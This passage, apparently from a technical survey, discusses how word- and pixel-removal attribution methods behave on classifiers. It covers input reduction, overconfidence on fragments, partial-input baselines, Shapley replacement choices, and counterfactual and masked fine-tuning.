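In a further trial, workers saw an original input with two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with the same number of words left after random deletion. They chose the input-reduction version 53.70% of the time on SQuAD and between 42% and 51% on SNLI. Feng and colleagues call this almost fifty-fifty, though on VQA it was 61.60%. So most of these fragments look to people like the result of deleting words at random. The trial does not show whether the models would have been as confident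 about the random versions.

### Shifting heatmaps

Developers often display attributions as a heatmap, with the important words in darker colors. When Feng and colleagues redrew the leave-one-out heatmap after each deletion, it changed abruptly, even though the deleted words supposedly did not matter. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement in a contest, "advertisement" went from the most important word at the second step to the least important at the third.

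They call this second-order sensitivity. Treat the deletion as a change $\delta$ in the input. To a first approximation, the prediction and its gradient change like this:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the effect of one part of the input depends on the others. The product $\nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta$ can be close to zero while $H\delta$ is large. The prediction then barely moves, but the attribution, which depends on the gradient, changes a lot. (Deleting a word is not a small change, so the formulas only illustrate the mechanism.)

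A heatmap can shift even when the model behaves reasonably. Suppose a classifier gives "a superb, brilliant film" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", 0.93 if either adjective is missing and 0.50 if both are. Leave-one-out gives each adjective a score of 0.02. Once "superb" is deleted, the score of "brilliant" rises to 0.43. This is reasonable because either adjective is enough to support the prediction. The change in the "advertisement" case is harder to defend, because the word's importance fell instead of rising. Deleting "advertisement" would have lowered the model's confidence more than deleting any other word, but after one more word was removed, deleting it lowered confidence the least.

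In both cases, scores computed on the full text poorly predict what happens after a deletion. A heatmap suggests that the model adds up separate contributions from each word, which Feng and colleagues point out is true only of models that take a weighted sum.

### Training models to be unsure

Feng and colleagues attribute the strange results mainly to overconfidence. Ordinary training does not reward a model for lowering its confidence when the input is no longer a sensible question. Overfitting late in training, which Guo and colleagues had blamed for overconfidence on ordinary data, does not seem to be the cause, because versions of DrQA saved early in training behaved much the same way under input reduction.

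Their repair was to run input reduction on every training example, collect the shortest fragments, and continue training the model on the objective given earlier, which rewards correct labels on regular examples and high entropy on the fragments. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$\mathbb{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while three equal probabilities have the maximum entropy of 1.10. The weight $\lambda$ on the entropy term was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of regular examples and two batches of fragments.

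They then ran input reduction again on the retrained models and repeated the human trials. The SNLI figures for people in this table are averages over the three labels.

| | Words left | Model accuracy on full inputs (%) | People's score on reduced inputs | People preferring them to random deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 31.7 → 51.6 | 53.7 → 62.8 |
| SNLI | 1.50 → 2.20 | 85.7 → 85.7 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 47.6 → 55.5 |
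| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 61.6 → 61.5 | 40.6 → 51.9 | 61.6 → 61.9 |

The question about Astor's money now shrinks to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52, instead of "did". Accuracy on full inputs did not fall. The benefit is clearest on SQuAD and small on SNLI, where people's accuracy on neutral pairs fell by two points. Part of the rise in people's scores must come from the extra words in the reduced inputs. In the comparison with random deletions, which holds length constant, SQuAD and SNLI improved but VQA did not.

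Feng and colleagues also tried the same training with randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths. It improved neither accuracy nor the reduced inputs, perhaps because the models were already unsure about random fragments, leaving little to correct. The measurements show that the original training made it harder to find a tiny fragment that preserved the prediction. They do not include calibration error, so they do not establish that confidence on fragments became accurate.

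A model can also express doubt if it has a label for doing so. In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) tested Pythia, a model trained on the VizWiz collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Many of these questions can't be answered from the photograph, so "unanswerable" is one of the answers the model learns to give. After Halbe deleted about half the words of each question, least important first, Pythia answered "unanswerable" 72% of the time.

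Pythia answered "unanswerable" to 58% of the complete questions. The deletions raised that share by 14 points, and accuracy fell from 53% to about 46%. When Halbe put the phrase "in not many words" in front of complete questions, which removes no information, the share rose to 91%. Pythia therefore seems to respond to odd wording at least as much as to missing information, so the increase after the deletions may not be the behavior Feng and colleagues wanted, though it looks similar.

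### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did almost the same thing with photographs. They masked one pixel at a time, always the one whose loss cost the least confidence, and looked for a minimal set of pixels $S$ that still gave the predicted class $c$ a probability above a threshold:

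$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Carter and colleagues set the masked pixels to the average value over all images. With $\tau = 0.99$, three kinds of CIFAR-10 network needed on average between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or roughly 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. When only 5% of the pixels in every test image were kept, the networks' average confidence was slightly higher than on the whole images. Four people shown 100 of these reduced images named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy was 68.2% with half the pixels visible, and people get about 94% on complete images.

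Correcting the confidence on whole images did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one network, a ResNet-18, from 2.5% to 1.0%, but the average pixel set grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For a VGG16 network it grew to 8.3%, but that average covers only the 23 very unusual test images that still reached a confidence of 0.99, down from 9,048. Ensembles needed larger pixel sets than their members did. Networks that Carter and colleagues trained and tested with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out also needed larger sets.

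Misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were initially less confident about the misclassified images.

On ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, a network needed about 9% of the pixels to reach a confidence of 0.90. Many of these pixels were near the border, away from the object. For a traffic light they showed sky, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. These predictions may not be baseless, since bamboo is evidence of a panda if most photographs with bamboo in that corner show pandas.

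### Do the leftover words predict the label?

The same doubt applies to text. Text that makes no sense to people can still contain information about the label, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples may have learned regularities that a crowd worker has never noticed. Researchers look for these regularities with partial-input baselines. They remove one part of every example, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy.

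In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the missing premise. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a more varied dataset of the same kind, it labelled about 53% correctly.

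The clues come from how people wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, crowd workers had to write one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. In a hurry, they used shortcuts. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, "nobody" contradicts almost any scene, and "outdoors" is a safe conclusion from a holiday photograph. Length is also a clue. About half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments, and about half of those with twelve or more are neutral.

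Newer examples written by language models have the same flaw. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT model trained on SNLI and shown only the hypotheses correctly labeled 72% of SNLI examples and 88% of examples written by GPT-4.

So a confident prediction from one word of a hypothesis may be something the model learned. It may even be calibrated by the frequency standard, in which case training for high entropy would make calibration worse. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs, made with one model, to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This fits the idea that the predictions are learned, because quirks of a single network would not transfer so well. Both models had learned from SNLI, so its regularities are the obvious common cause.

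But the reading fails on one of Feng and colleagues' own examples. The premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrinks to "dancing". The model still predicts contradiction, with a confidence of 0.71. Gururangan and colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise for 8.8% of entailments, but only 0.2% of the rest. With equal numbers of each label, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments. Dropping words leaves no gap in the text, so the model receives "dancing" as a complete hypothesis, and the right answer by the dataset's frequencies is entailment.

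On SQuAD, much less information remains. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a question-answering model on paragraphs with randomly assigned questions, so the question was useless. The model scored 14.8 on word overlap, compared with 79.1 with intact questions, and gave exactly the right answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 70.7%. The word "did" adds almost nothing to the paragraph, so a confidence of 0.91 is far above what the evidence usually supports. The SQuAD examples therefore make a stronger case for overconfidence than the SNLI ones.

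A low score also needs careful interpretation, because a partial-input baseline can find only the clues in its part of the input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had looked free of clues.

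### Whether models use the clues

A partial-input baseline is a different model from the one under study. It has to use the cues in the partial input because it receives nothing else, while a model trained on complete examples can use the rest of the input instead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the point for recent work, stating that a successful baseline proves that a cue exists but not that a model uses it.

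Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used 600 edited examples to test whether models ignore context. They picked cases that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote its context so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would therefore get every edited example wrong. In one example, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which changed a hypothesis about riding in a desert from false to true.

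A RoBERTa model trained on complete examples mostly used the context. It averaged 73% accuracy on the edited SNLI cases and about 75% on a related task. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI was 91%, so the clues reduced its accuracy somewhat. When the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, accuracy was only 42%. Plots of confidence before and after the edits also show a small group of examples for which the model stayed confident in the old label.

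Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that how often models change their predictions when part of the input is swapped depends on the dataset. They replaced the premise with one from an unrelated example, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label, and counted how often a model changed its earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE, a small entailment dataset, did so at least 97% of the time, compared with between 47% and 82% for those trained on MNLI. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, models switched to "no answer" in at least 97.6% of mismatched pairs.

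Elazar and colleagues replaced the premise instead of deleting it because a model trained on full inputs may repeat its prediction on a partial input for two different reasons. It may be relying on what remains, or it may be behaving unpredictably because the input is unlike anything it has seen. The output is the same in both cases, and this ambiguity also affects input reduction. Feng and colleagues answered the question of clues by saying that the clues in SNLI are in the hypothesis, which is the part they cut. That does not settle the question, because input reduction could cut a hypothesis down to exactly the word that gives the label away.

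### The effect of searching

Input reduction searches for fragments that leave the model's prediction unchanged, rather than sampling fragments. It can therefore find confident predictions even if the model is seldom confident about fragments.

Suppose a model is right about 60% of fragments, and its confidence is 0.5 for half of them and 0.7 for the other half, with no connection to which ones it gets right. Its average confidence then matches its accuracy. Suppose we then take five fragments of each text and keep the one with the highest confidence. If the five values are independent, the highest is 0.7 in 31 cases out of 32, and the model looks overconfident by about ten points. Input reduction chooses from many more than five fragments, since a ten-word question has 55 fragments of just one or two words.

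Searching also distorts the measured accuracy, but in the opposite direction. The search uses the model's prediction on the full text to choose which words to keep, and every reduced input keeps that prediction. Accuracy on the reduced SNLI examples is therefore the same as on the full ones, 85.7%, with an average of 1.5 words left. The model would not have this help with one-word hypotheses from any other source. Because confidence is only slightly lower on the reduced examples, an ECE computed on them with the labels of the full texts could easily make the model look well calibrated.

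Carter and colleagues ran the control that the text experiments lack, a comparison with pixels chosen at random. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Pixels kept | Network trained on whole images | New networks trained on images cut the same way |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2 | |
| 5%, found by searching | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 10.1 | 51.3 |

The original network does no better than guessing on random remnants. The searched remnants are also specific to the network used to select them. Another ResNet-18, trained in the same way from different starting values, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. This is much poorer transfer than on SNLI, where agreement was 81.3%.

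Carter and colleagues interpreted the 95.0% differently. They argue that because new networks can learn to classify the searched remnants almost perfectly, the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset and are not an artifact of poor calibration. Another of their results casts doubt on this. A smaller network, ResNet-20, gets 92.5% when it learns from whole images, but 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet-18 had selected. Since part of an image can't contain more evidence than the whole, the extra accuracy must come from the selection itself. Which pixels remain depends on what the ResNet-18 predicted, and a new network can learn to infer that prediction from them.

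The random remnants don't have this leak, so the new networks' 51.3% accuracy on them is solid evidence that fragments meaningless to people can be informative. The contrast is even larger on ImageNet. New networks reached 64.5% accuracy with a random 10% of the pixels, while the network trained on whole images was right 0.75% of the time, making almost no use of the evidence in those pixels. By the frequency standard, a model should often be fairly confident in the right class for such images.

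The results most relevant to an attribution depend on how the method picks its altered inputs. LIME and Shapley estimates draw many random subsets, so they rarely produce a fragment like "did", and the failures on random pixels are more relevant to them. Removing words by a fixed rule also tends to break predictions. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, stripped whole word classes from prompts, and the accuracy of recent language models fell as more words were removed. But a method that searches for the smallest set of words with good sufficiency does what input reduction does, and unless something else constrains it, it will tend to return the same kind of fragment as its explanation.

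## Comparing ways to remove words, and training models to expect it

Researchers agree that a question-answering model can give a confident answer when the question is only the word "did", but they disagree about what this means for attribution. Some hold that a trained model's output on an odd input is a fact about the model, so an explanation that uses it is accurate. Others hold that odd inputs make the explanation unreliable, and have proposed removing words in ways that disturb the model less or training the model on texts with missing words.

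### The case against odd inputs

According to Hase and colleagues, the most concrete complaint came from Sara Hooker and colleagues in 2019. When a model does worse on altered inputs, the drop alone can't show whether the missing information or the unfamiliar form of the inputs caused it. Hase and colleagues reply that this ambiguity doesn't exist for a single trained model, because replacing the words is what changed its output. Asking what the output would have been if such inputs were familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

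Hase and colleagues' own objection concerns what people take the score to mean. They use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that gives people a different kind of information from what they expect. For example, readers might think that the highlighted words led to a decision when the system picked them out afterwards. They argue that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. The score should therefore depend on the training data and how the training algorithm learns from it, not on the random seed (which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples) or the model prior (the tendencies a network has before it sees any data).

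The problem is worst in their classifier for single words from a sentiment dictionary, because every score is the output for a word minus the output for a lone mask token. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different seeds, agree on every word in the dictionary but give the mask token 0.30 and 0.80. A word that both copies rate at 0.60 then gets a score of 0.30 from one and −0.20 from the other, so it counts as evidence for "positive" in one explanation and against it in the other.

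Hase and colleagues did not measure how much the seed changes explanations of longer texts. They also note that seeds affect predictions on ordinary inputs, so the difference between altered and ordinary inputs is one of degree. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) studied a related effect in tabular data, such as credit applications. They altered inputs until a network's prediction changed, then ran the altered inputs through networks that differed only in the seed or in one training example. The networks disagreed in up to 94% of cases.

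That figure is close to a worst case. Many of these methods look for the smallest change that flips the label, which leaves the input so near the network's decision boundary that a slight shift in the boundary flips the label back. The pixel remnants that Carter and colleagues found by searching also transferred poorly to a network trained from different starting values. Neither result covers the random removals that LIME and Shapley estimates mostly use.

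How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who will run the classifier on damaged scans with missing words needs to know how it behaves on them, including any behavior that depends on the random seed, but someone who wants to know what it learned from film reviews doesn't need this information.

### Independent and plausible replacement

A similar dispute has grown up around Shapley values, mostly for tables of data. A Shapley calculation needs a value $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ are known, so something has to stand in for the others, $\bar{S}$. The two main candidates are

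$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{pl}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Independent replacement draws the missing values from the dataset without regard to the known ones. Plausible replacement draws them from cases that match the known ones, and Covert and colleagues defend averaging over these draws. Papers often call the two approaches off-manifold and on-manifold, where the data manifold is the region where real inputs lie.

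Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations in the world outside the computer. To find the effect of a cause, one sets it by hand and leaves everything else alone. Causal inference calls this an intervention and writes it $do(X_S = x_S)$:

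$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

Merely observing a value is different, because the observation also changes what one should expect of any correlated feature.

Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features, A and B, which are always equal and are 1 half the time. The model returns A and ignores B. When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must add up to 0.5. Independent replacement assigns all of it to A. Plausible replacement assigns 0.25 to each feature, because knowing that either feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Janzing and colleagues consider the equal split plainly wrong, since the model does not use B.

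Now take another model that returns B and ignores A. The two models give the same output in every case that can occur, but independent replacement gives them opposite explanations. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to independent replacement running a model on combinations absent from its training data, where its behavior is uncontrolled, and describes the problem as "garbage-in-garbage-out".

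No attribution can satisfy both sides in this example. Suppose that a feature the model does not use must get zero, that models with identical outputs on all real cases must get identical scores, and that the scores must add up to 0.5. One model does not use B, so B must get zero there, and the other does not use A, so A must get zero there. Because the two models must have identical scores, both features get zero in both models, and the scores cannot add up to 0.5.

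Frye and colleagues showed how this could hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then continued training with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The importance of sex fell to zero with independent replacement, but with plausible replacement the two networks' explanations were similar, because other features carry information about sex. By Janzing and colleagues' definition, the zero is correct, because changing the entry for sex would no longer change the output. But it would still mislead anyone checking whether the network treats men and women differently.

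They also ran a test with a known answer. Each of 10,000 artificial data points had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so those five should get the highest scores. A standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, classified every point correctly. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to rank the five features highest when there was little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Plausible replacement made far fewer errors. Independent replacement creates outliers because it mixes values from different data points, which breaks the agreement between features.

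The outlier test is good evidence that independent replacement can go wrong on a task that depends on correlations. But the five features are the right answer because they break a pattern in the data, and plausible replacement is designed to capture such patterns. The test would not persuade someone who wants to know which inputs the program reads.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a middle way. Two of the three had defended independent replacement with Janzing. They keep the intervention but average only over inputs in a region $\mathcal{Z}$ where the data lie:

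$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

This limits the influence of correlations without relying on outputs far from the data. The conflict above remains, however, because if $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only the combinations of A and B that occur, the credit is again split evenly.

Taufiq and colleagues reject an earlier compromise by Yeh and colleagues, which multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input. Their counterexample has two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so the only feature the model uses gets no credit. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, plausible replacement violates key axioms and takes a lot of computation, while independent replacement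 uses the model on kinds of inputs it was not trained on.

Neighboring words in a text depend strongly on each other, so replacing words independently quickly produces nonsense such as "dull plot but Tuesday acting". Dropping words or inserting mask tokens also moves inputs off the data manifold. To keep inputs on it, researchers used language models to fill in the missing words.

### Filling the gap with a language model

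Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give an example of what can go wrong when a removed word isn't replaced with a plausible one. A classifier labels "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with a confidence of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space after a text, lowers the confidence to 0.890. On their log-odds scale, the comma gets a score of 2.5, meaning that its removal cuts the odds of "positive" almost sixfold, even though a comma is little evidence of a good film.

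Their method, input marginalization, is the plausible fill-in described earlier. BERT, which learned to guess masked words in pretraining, supplies the probability of each candidate word $w$ at position $i$:

$$f(y \mid x_{-i}) \approx \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(y \mid x_{-i}, w)$$

The word "a" has a probability of 0.009 in the comma's place and leaves the classifier's output at 0.977. "Not" lowers the output to 0.457 but has a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 words and word pieces, and Kim and colleagues save time by skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001.

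To evaluate the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 film-review sentences with words sampled from BERT, up to 20% of each sentence, and averaged the classifier's confidence as more words were replaced. The average, where lower is better, was 0.497 for marginalization, 0.528 for padding tokens and 0.517 for an unknown-word token. Words that people had rated as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with marginalization, compared with 0.175 with padding.

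In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced the advantage but showed that it depends on the test. They added a simpler method to the comparison, leave-one-out with the word deleted, and ran the evaluation both with BERT's replacements and with plain deletion.

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT replacement | 0.492 | 0.507 |
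| SST-2 (film reviews) | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI (entailment) | BERT replacement | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI (entailment) | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

An attribution method scores better on tests that remove words the same way it does. Pham and colleagues point out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness have this bias in principle, so a high comprehensiveness score may partly reflect a shared removal method. They found no evidence that marginalization beats leave-one-out on tests without this bias, including tests that retrain the classifier. Marginalization also agreed less with human highlights, scoring 0.09 against leave-one-out's 0.23 on a reading-comprehension dataset, although this agreement measures plausibility and is weak evidence about faithfulness.

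Pham and colleagues mainly object that predictable words score close to zero, because BERT puts them back. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when it is masked, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963. The scores of all three stayed near zero when they replaced the classifier's last layer with random values, so the scores could not reflect anything that layer had learned. The problem is common, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

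A score near zero is defensible for a single word. Someone who reads the sentence without "hot" loses no information, and by the frequency standard the classifier's confidence should not change. But all three words score near zero, although together they contradict the accompanying sentence about preparing cars for racing. Kim and colleagues' formula can also remove several words jointly, and Pham and colleagues suggest using it on phrases, so the problem comes from combining plausible replacement with the removal of one word at a time.

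They also checked how much damage removal does to accuracy:

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

These figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Removing one word does little damage, so a language model has little to repair. LIME removes many words from its texts, which leaves more room for improvement. Filling those gaps with BERT's top guesses gave LIME a small but consistent advantage in the retraining tests, but did not improve its agreement with human highlights.

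Generating plausible replacements can also take the filling model outside its training data. Kim and colleagues replaced at most 20% of the words because BERT learned to fill gaps in mostly complete texts. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports a similar limit when using a generative model to fill in missing parts of images. It has to remove whole patches because filling scattered single pixels is out-of-distribution for the generator.

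### Five removal methods compared

Hase and colleagues compared all five removal methods on the same task. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds for each combination, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Since the choice of words did not depend on the method, Hase and colleagues attributed any difference in accuracy to how far each method moves the input from the training distribution.

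Attention masking and mask tokens did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-placed method by up to 1.6 points with BERT and 5.5 points with RoBERTa. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Plausible fill-ins, the only method that produces normal-looking text, regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method and took over ten times as long to compute.

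Mask tokens work well even though a classifier never encounters them in its own training, which was Kim and colleagues' reason for leaving them out of their comparison. BERT and RoBERTa encounter them throughout pretraining, and some of that familiarity probably survives. Attention masking keeps the remaining words in their original positions, whereas dropping words moves them together.

Plausible fill-ins did poorly, but some of the 10-point gap may come from how they were tested. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues made ten randomly cut versions of each text and took a majority vote of the predictions. For fill-ins, they used only one version to save computing time. If a two-label classifier is right on about 70% of the cut versions of a text, a vote over ten versions is right about 90% of the time, with ties broken at random. Fill-ins also have a weakness at 80% removal, where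 BERT has little context to guess from and nothing in the completed text marks which words are guesses.

Accuracy is a reasonable way to rank removal methods, but a limited measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Removing words should lower accuracy even for an ideal model, and nobody knows by how much, so we can't tell from the experiment how close the best method comes to that ideal. The methods also leave slightly different information behind, since only some of them show where a word was missing. Finally, accuracy depends only on the predicted label, while attributions are calculated from changes in confidence. A classifier's confidence could move from 0.90 to 0.55 or 0.99 on every cut text without affecting accuracy, as long as the labels stayed correct.

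### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to make altered inputs part of the training data. They call it counterfactual training, and it adds one step to the ordinary procedure:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, and then which words to keep.
3. Remove the other words with the removal method that the explanations will use later.
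4. Give the shortened text the label of the full one, and add it to the batch, which doubles in size.
5. Train on the whole batch as usual.

Keeping the label may look like a mistake. If "dull plot but superb acting" is positive, why should "plot acting" be? Hase and colleagues answer that an ideal model would learn to predict from whatever evidence is left, knowing that the missing words could have changed the label, and that its confidence would be calibrated accordingly. The training loss shows why. Suppose the shortened text "dull plot but ___ acting" comes from positive reviews 70% of the time. If the model gives "positive" a probability of $q$, its average cross-entropy on this text is

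$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1 - q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. So counterfactual training aims at the true frequency given the remaining words. Feng and colleagues' entropy training pushes the same output toward 0.5. A real network will reach neither target exactly, and it can become overconfident on shortened texts for the same reasons as on full ones.

Choosing words at random also avoids the leak in the pixel experiments, where the choice of what to keep depended on a network's prediction. But randomly cut texts do not exactly match those an explanation method will produce. Matching them would mean computing explanations throughout training, which could multiply the number of model runs by up to a thousand. Hase and colleagues used real explanations only in the last round of training and found that scores were sometimes close to those of standard models.

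For BERT on SNLI, counterfactual training raised accuracy on texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points. It almost erased the differences between removal methods, which suggests that the choice of method matters less than whether the model was trained on that kind of gap. The experiments did not include counterfactual training with plausible fill-ins because of the computation required. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, on a medical evidence dataset, and there was no loss on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

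They don't claim to have removed the seed's influence entirely, and accuracy can't show whether they did. A direct check would be to compare explanations of the same text across the ten seeds, before and after counterfactual training.

### What happened to the explanation scores

Most explanation scores were worse for counterfactually trained models, even though these models handle missing words better. Hase and colleagues used attention masking and 500 test texts from each of six datasets. This table shows results on SNLI and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, for three ways of choosing the important words. The scores are on a scale of 100, with standard models first and counterfactually trained models second.

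| Dataset | Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 20.0 → 27.1 | 82.2 → 75.3 |
| SNLI | Random search | −1.5 → 15.4 | 87.4 → 84.6 |
| SNLI | Parallel local search | −1.7 → 14.2 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 2.2 → −1.6 | 52.0 → 36.3 |
| BoolQ | Random search | −0.6 → −2.5 | 55.8 → 31.6 |
| BoolQ | Parallel local search | −1.2 → −3.5 | 72.8 → 47.8 |

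The largest fall for random search is 24.16 points of comprehensiveness on BoolQ, where accuracy on full texts changed by less than half a point. Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores of standard models are inflated. When altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find a set of words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1, so the explanation scores well because of a weakness in the model.

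That is probably part of the reason, but it may not account for all 24 points. A model trained on fragments also learns to use whatever evidence remains. If a passage answers a question twice, a standard model may fail when one of the two sentences is removed, while a retrained model can rely on the other. The retrained model's comprehensiveness would then be lower because its behavior had really changed. Either way, a comprehensiveness of 56 on one model and 32 on another does not show that the first has the better explanation, and choosing a model for its higher scores would be a mistake.

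Random search, a deliberately crude method, draws random sets of words of the permitted size, runs the model on each, and keeps the set with the best score. When both methods used about 1,000 model runs, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, beating random search on three of five datasets with standard models and on four of five after counterfactual training.

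Hase and colleagues' parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets, repeatedly swaps a kept word for a removed one, and accepts the swap if the score improves. It beat LIME by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness.

The design of these comparisons favors search, because a search optimizes the score used to evaluate it, while LIME fits a linear model to the predictions without using that score. The results do show that LIME often misses sets of words that score much better on the standard measures, but they don't show whether the best-scoring sets are good explanations.

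De Cao and colleagues had raised a related objection in 2020. In their example, a model decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer returns a single 8, although the model counts every 8 and every 1. Hase and colleagues reply that the search worked correctly but had the wrong objective. Anyone who wants all the digits that the model uses, they argue, should define "uses" and search for that. This is a fair defense of search methods, but the objection still applies to sufficiency itself.

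### Later work on training with gaps

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea from a few fixed levels of removal to every level. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact, and for each text in the other half they draw a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of the words with mask tokens. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa models trained this way did as well on full texts as models with ordinary training. However, the training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model did not converge on two artificial reasoning tasks.

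Madsen and colleagues also tested models on texts with every word masked, where the expected accuracy is known. Such a text reveals only its length, so a model should do at least as well as always choosing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so they must have often given these texts less common labels, which is consistent with missingness bias. Masked fine-tuning brought accuracy up to the expected level.

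To look for signs that partly masked texts were out-of-distribution, they used a statistical test that compares the network's internal values on a test text with its values on randomly masked validation texts. They ran it on texts masked in the order given by each attribution method, because targeted masking can affect a network differently from random masking. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing does not prove that an input is in-distribution, and the test also flagged a few fully masked datasets on which accuracy was fine.

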